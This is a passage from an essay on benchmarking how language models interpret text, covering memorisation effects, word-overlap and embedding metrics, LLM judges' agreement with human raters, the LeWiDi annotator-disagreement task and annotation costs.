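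Memorising the questions would produce such a fall, but so would general sensitivity to wording or slightly less clear rewordings. The researchers included questions from both the training and test portions of the benchmarks, and the models' answers varied similarly on both. If memorisation were the main cause, the effect might be larger on the training questions, which developers are freer to use. The comparison isn't decisive, because both portions have been online for years.

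### Scoring an interpretation

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but readers can word a correct interpretation in many ways. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of benchmarks used exact matching for at least some answers. This works for a one-word answer such as "Germany" but would reject almost every good paraphrase. SQuAD uses both exact matching and a more forgiving score, word-level F1, which is twice the number of words two texts share divided by the total number of words in both.

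"Many people know why Lenin abandoned Socialism" drops "don't" from the reader's eight-word version and so reverses its meaning, but it shares the other seven words and scores 14/15, or 0.93, for word overlap. "Few people understand Lenin's change of course" is closer in meaning but shares only "people", so it scores 2/15, or 0.13.

BLEU and ROUGE, which also count shared words, have the same weakness. How much it matters depends on the material. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), their scores for answers to legal questions had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 with human scores. But *BenGER* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.7 with blind human grades for 45 solutions to German legal problems. Perhaps good solutions to those problems tend to use the same technical terms, so shared words are a reasonable sign of quality. Two readers who interpret a forum post well have much less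 reason to choose the same words.

Embedding metrics such as BERTScore can match synonyms, but in the r/ChangeMyView collection BERTScore was high for almost everything, so it barely distinguished good interpretations from bad ones. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) found something similar with Greek exam questions. Different models' average BERTScores were all between 64 and 71 percent, while a language model acting as judge gave one model 31 percent and another 84 percent. One completely wrong mathematics answer received a BERTScore of 0.70 and a zero from the judge.

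BERTScore also tends to score texts higher than people do. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), which tested how well simplified legal sentences kept their meaning, it did so in 82 percent of cases. BERTScore still had the second-highest correlation with human ratings among the metrics tested. A metric that ranks texts fairly well can therefore let through bad ones if someone uses it with a fixed pass mark.

BERTScore is not always better than counting words, either. It did somewhat better than BLEU and ROUGE in *BALSAM* (2025), a set of tests for Arabic, but worse than word-overlap metrics in *CUS-QA* (2025), whose questions require local knowledge. In both studies, a language model judge came closest to human ratings. When *CUS-QA* compared whole systems on text questions, a Llama 3.3 judge's scores usually correlated above 0.95 with people's. For individual answers, the correlations for model judges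 were only about 0.6 to 0.8. Errors on single answers partly cancel out in an average, so a judge that ranks systems well may still be unreliable at deciding whether one interpretation is right.

Model judges do best when given a specific question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people and a model judge decided whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with people almost as closely (kappa 0.71) as people agreed with each other (0.76).

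An AI judge can agree with a human annotator about as well as two people agree with each other, yet often miss the labels both people chose. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a Llama 3.3 judge classified whether a chatbot had maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned a claim after a user disagreed. Its agreement with a human annotator was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. But where both people had chosen the same category, the judge chose it only 45 percent of the time. That figure rose to 85 percent when the researchers merged the categories into two, keeping the claim or dropping it.

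Agreement among model judges is even weaker evidence. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three models that rated the stance of a text agreed with each other about as well as three people did (average correlations of 0.79 and 0.77). But models can agree with each other and still rate texts differently from people, as they did in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026). When rating how comprehensive legal answers were, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with each other much better than three people did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), yet their ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average.

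Those correlations are low partly because the human raters disagreed with one another. By a rough calculation, if agreement among three raters is as low as 0.09, even a perfect judge's expected correlation with their average rating is only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is therefore not as weak as it looks, though the researchers are right to warn against simply replacing people with such judges.

None of these studies had judges score interpretations of forum posts, but their results suggest asking a judge about specific points instead of for an overall mark. A judge also relies on its own background knowledge, so if it doesn't know an abbreviation, it may mark a correct expansion wrong unless a reference answer includes it.

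### Better tests and what they cost

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend that models predict the whole range of people's answers. Research teams have competed to do this since 2021 in the Learning with Disagreements shared task (LeWiDi). *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which used four datasets about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. Teams had to predict how annotators' answers to each item were distributed and what each annotator had answered.

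Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it because it can behave counterintuitively. In the example with five readers, a model that matches them perfectly scores 0.97, while a perfect match with five unanimous readers scores zero. A model that gives zero probability to an answer someone chose gets an infinitely bad score. For irony and inference, the organisers used Manhattan distance, which is zero for any perfect match. For the two datasets with rating scales, they used Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. On the six-point sarcasm scale, predicting 5 when everyone answered 6 gives a distance of 1, while predicting 1 gives a distance of 5.

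The next table shows errors in predicting individual annotators' labels and ratings. For irony and inference, the error is the percentage of labels the system got wrong. For the other two, it is the average distance between the system's prediction and the annotator's rating, as a percentage of the scale.

| | Annotators | Best system | Always predicting the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9 | 31.6 |
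| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6 | 23.9 |
| Inference | 4 | 12.4 | 34.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 8.0 | 36.2 |

Systems did much better than the simple guess when the same four people had labelled everything, but barely beat it on irony. The organisers suspect that the large number of annotators made irony harder. The four annotators had also written explanations of their answers. The leading systems used these explanations, which most datasets don't contain. Systems did a little better at predicting the overall share of annotators who saw irony. The best system's estimate was off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the simple guess.

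Sorensen and Choi won the competition overall (*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). They gave a language model as many of one annotator's previous answers as possible, had it predict that person's next answer, and then combined the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues came second with a similar method that used ten examples per person (*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, 2025). Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether a system can predict a stranger's interpretation.

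Collecting many judgments per item can be cheap if people only move a slider. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for 20 judgments, so 50 judgments on each of 500 pairs would cost $375 before fees. Written interpretations cost more. At the $2 that Sugawara and colleagues paid for each multiple-choice question, the same number of interpretations would cost $50,000, though rewording a sentence should take less time than writing a question with four options.

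Datasets can also record details about the annotators. In LeWiDi, the winning team gained a lot from people's previous answers and almost nothing from details such as age and gender. Another team, which used a smaller model, benefited from nationality and ethnicity. For social references and abbreviations, it would be more useful to know whether each annotator recognised the expression. Researchers would have to ask this after the annotator had interpreted the sentence, because asking first would give the annotator a cue. Detailed records make annotators easier to identify, which limits what researchers can publish.

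Giving different annotators different amounts of context would show which disagreements come from missing information. Presenting each item with three different amounts of context would require three groups of annotators, because someone who has read the whole post can't then judge part of it as if they hadn't read the rest. This would roughly triple the cost of annotation.

Testing a model on posts written after its training ended rules out memorised answers, but the test goes out of date with the next generation of models. Scores from different years are also hard to compare because the posts differ. New posts may mention events or slang that no model could have learned about, so a wrong answer on them isn't evidence of poor inference.

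Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model's world knowledge separately when a benchmark requires it but isn't meant to measure it. For the complaint about Instagram, a researcher could ask in one session what "BLM" can stand for and in another what the writer means, then repeat the second question in a third session with a note explaining the movement. If the model succeeds only with the note, it either lacked knowledge of the expansion or failed to use it, and its answer in the first session would help to show which. If it fails even with the note, missing knowledge of the abbreviation doesn't fully explain the failure.
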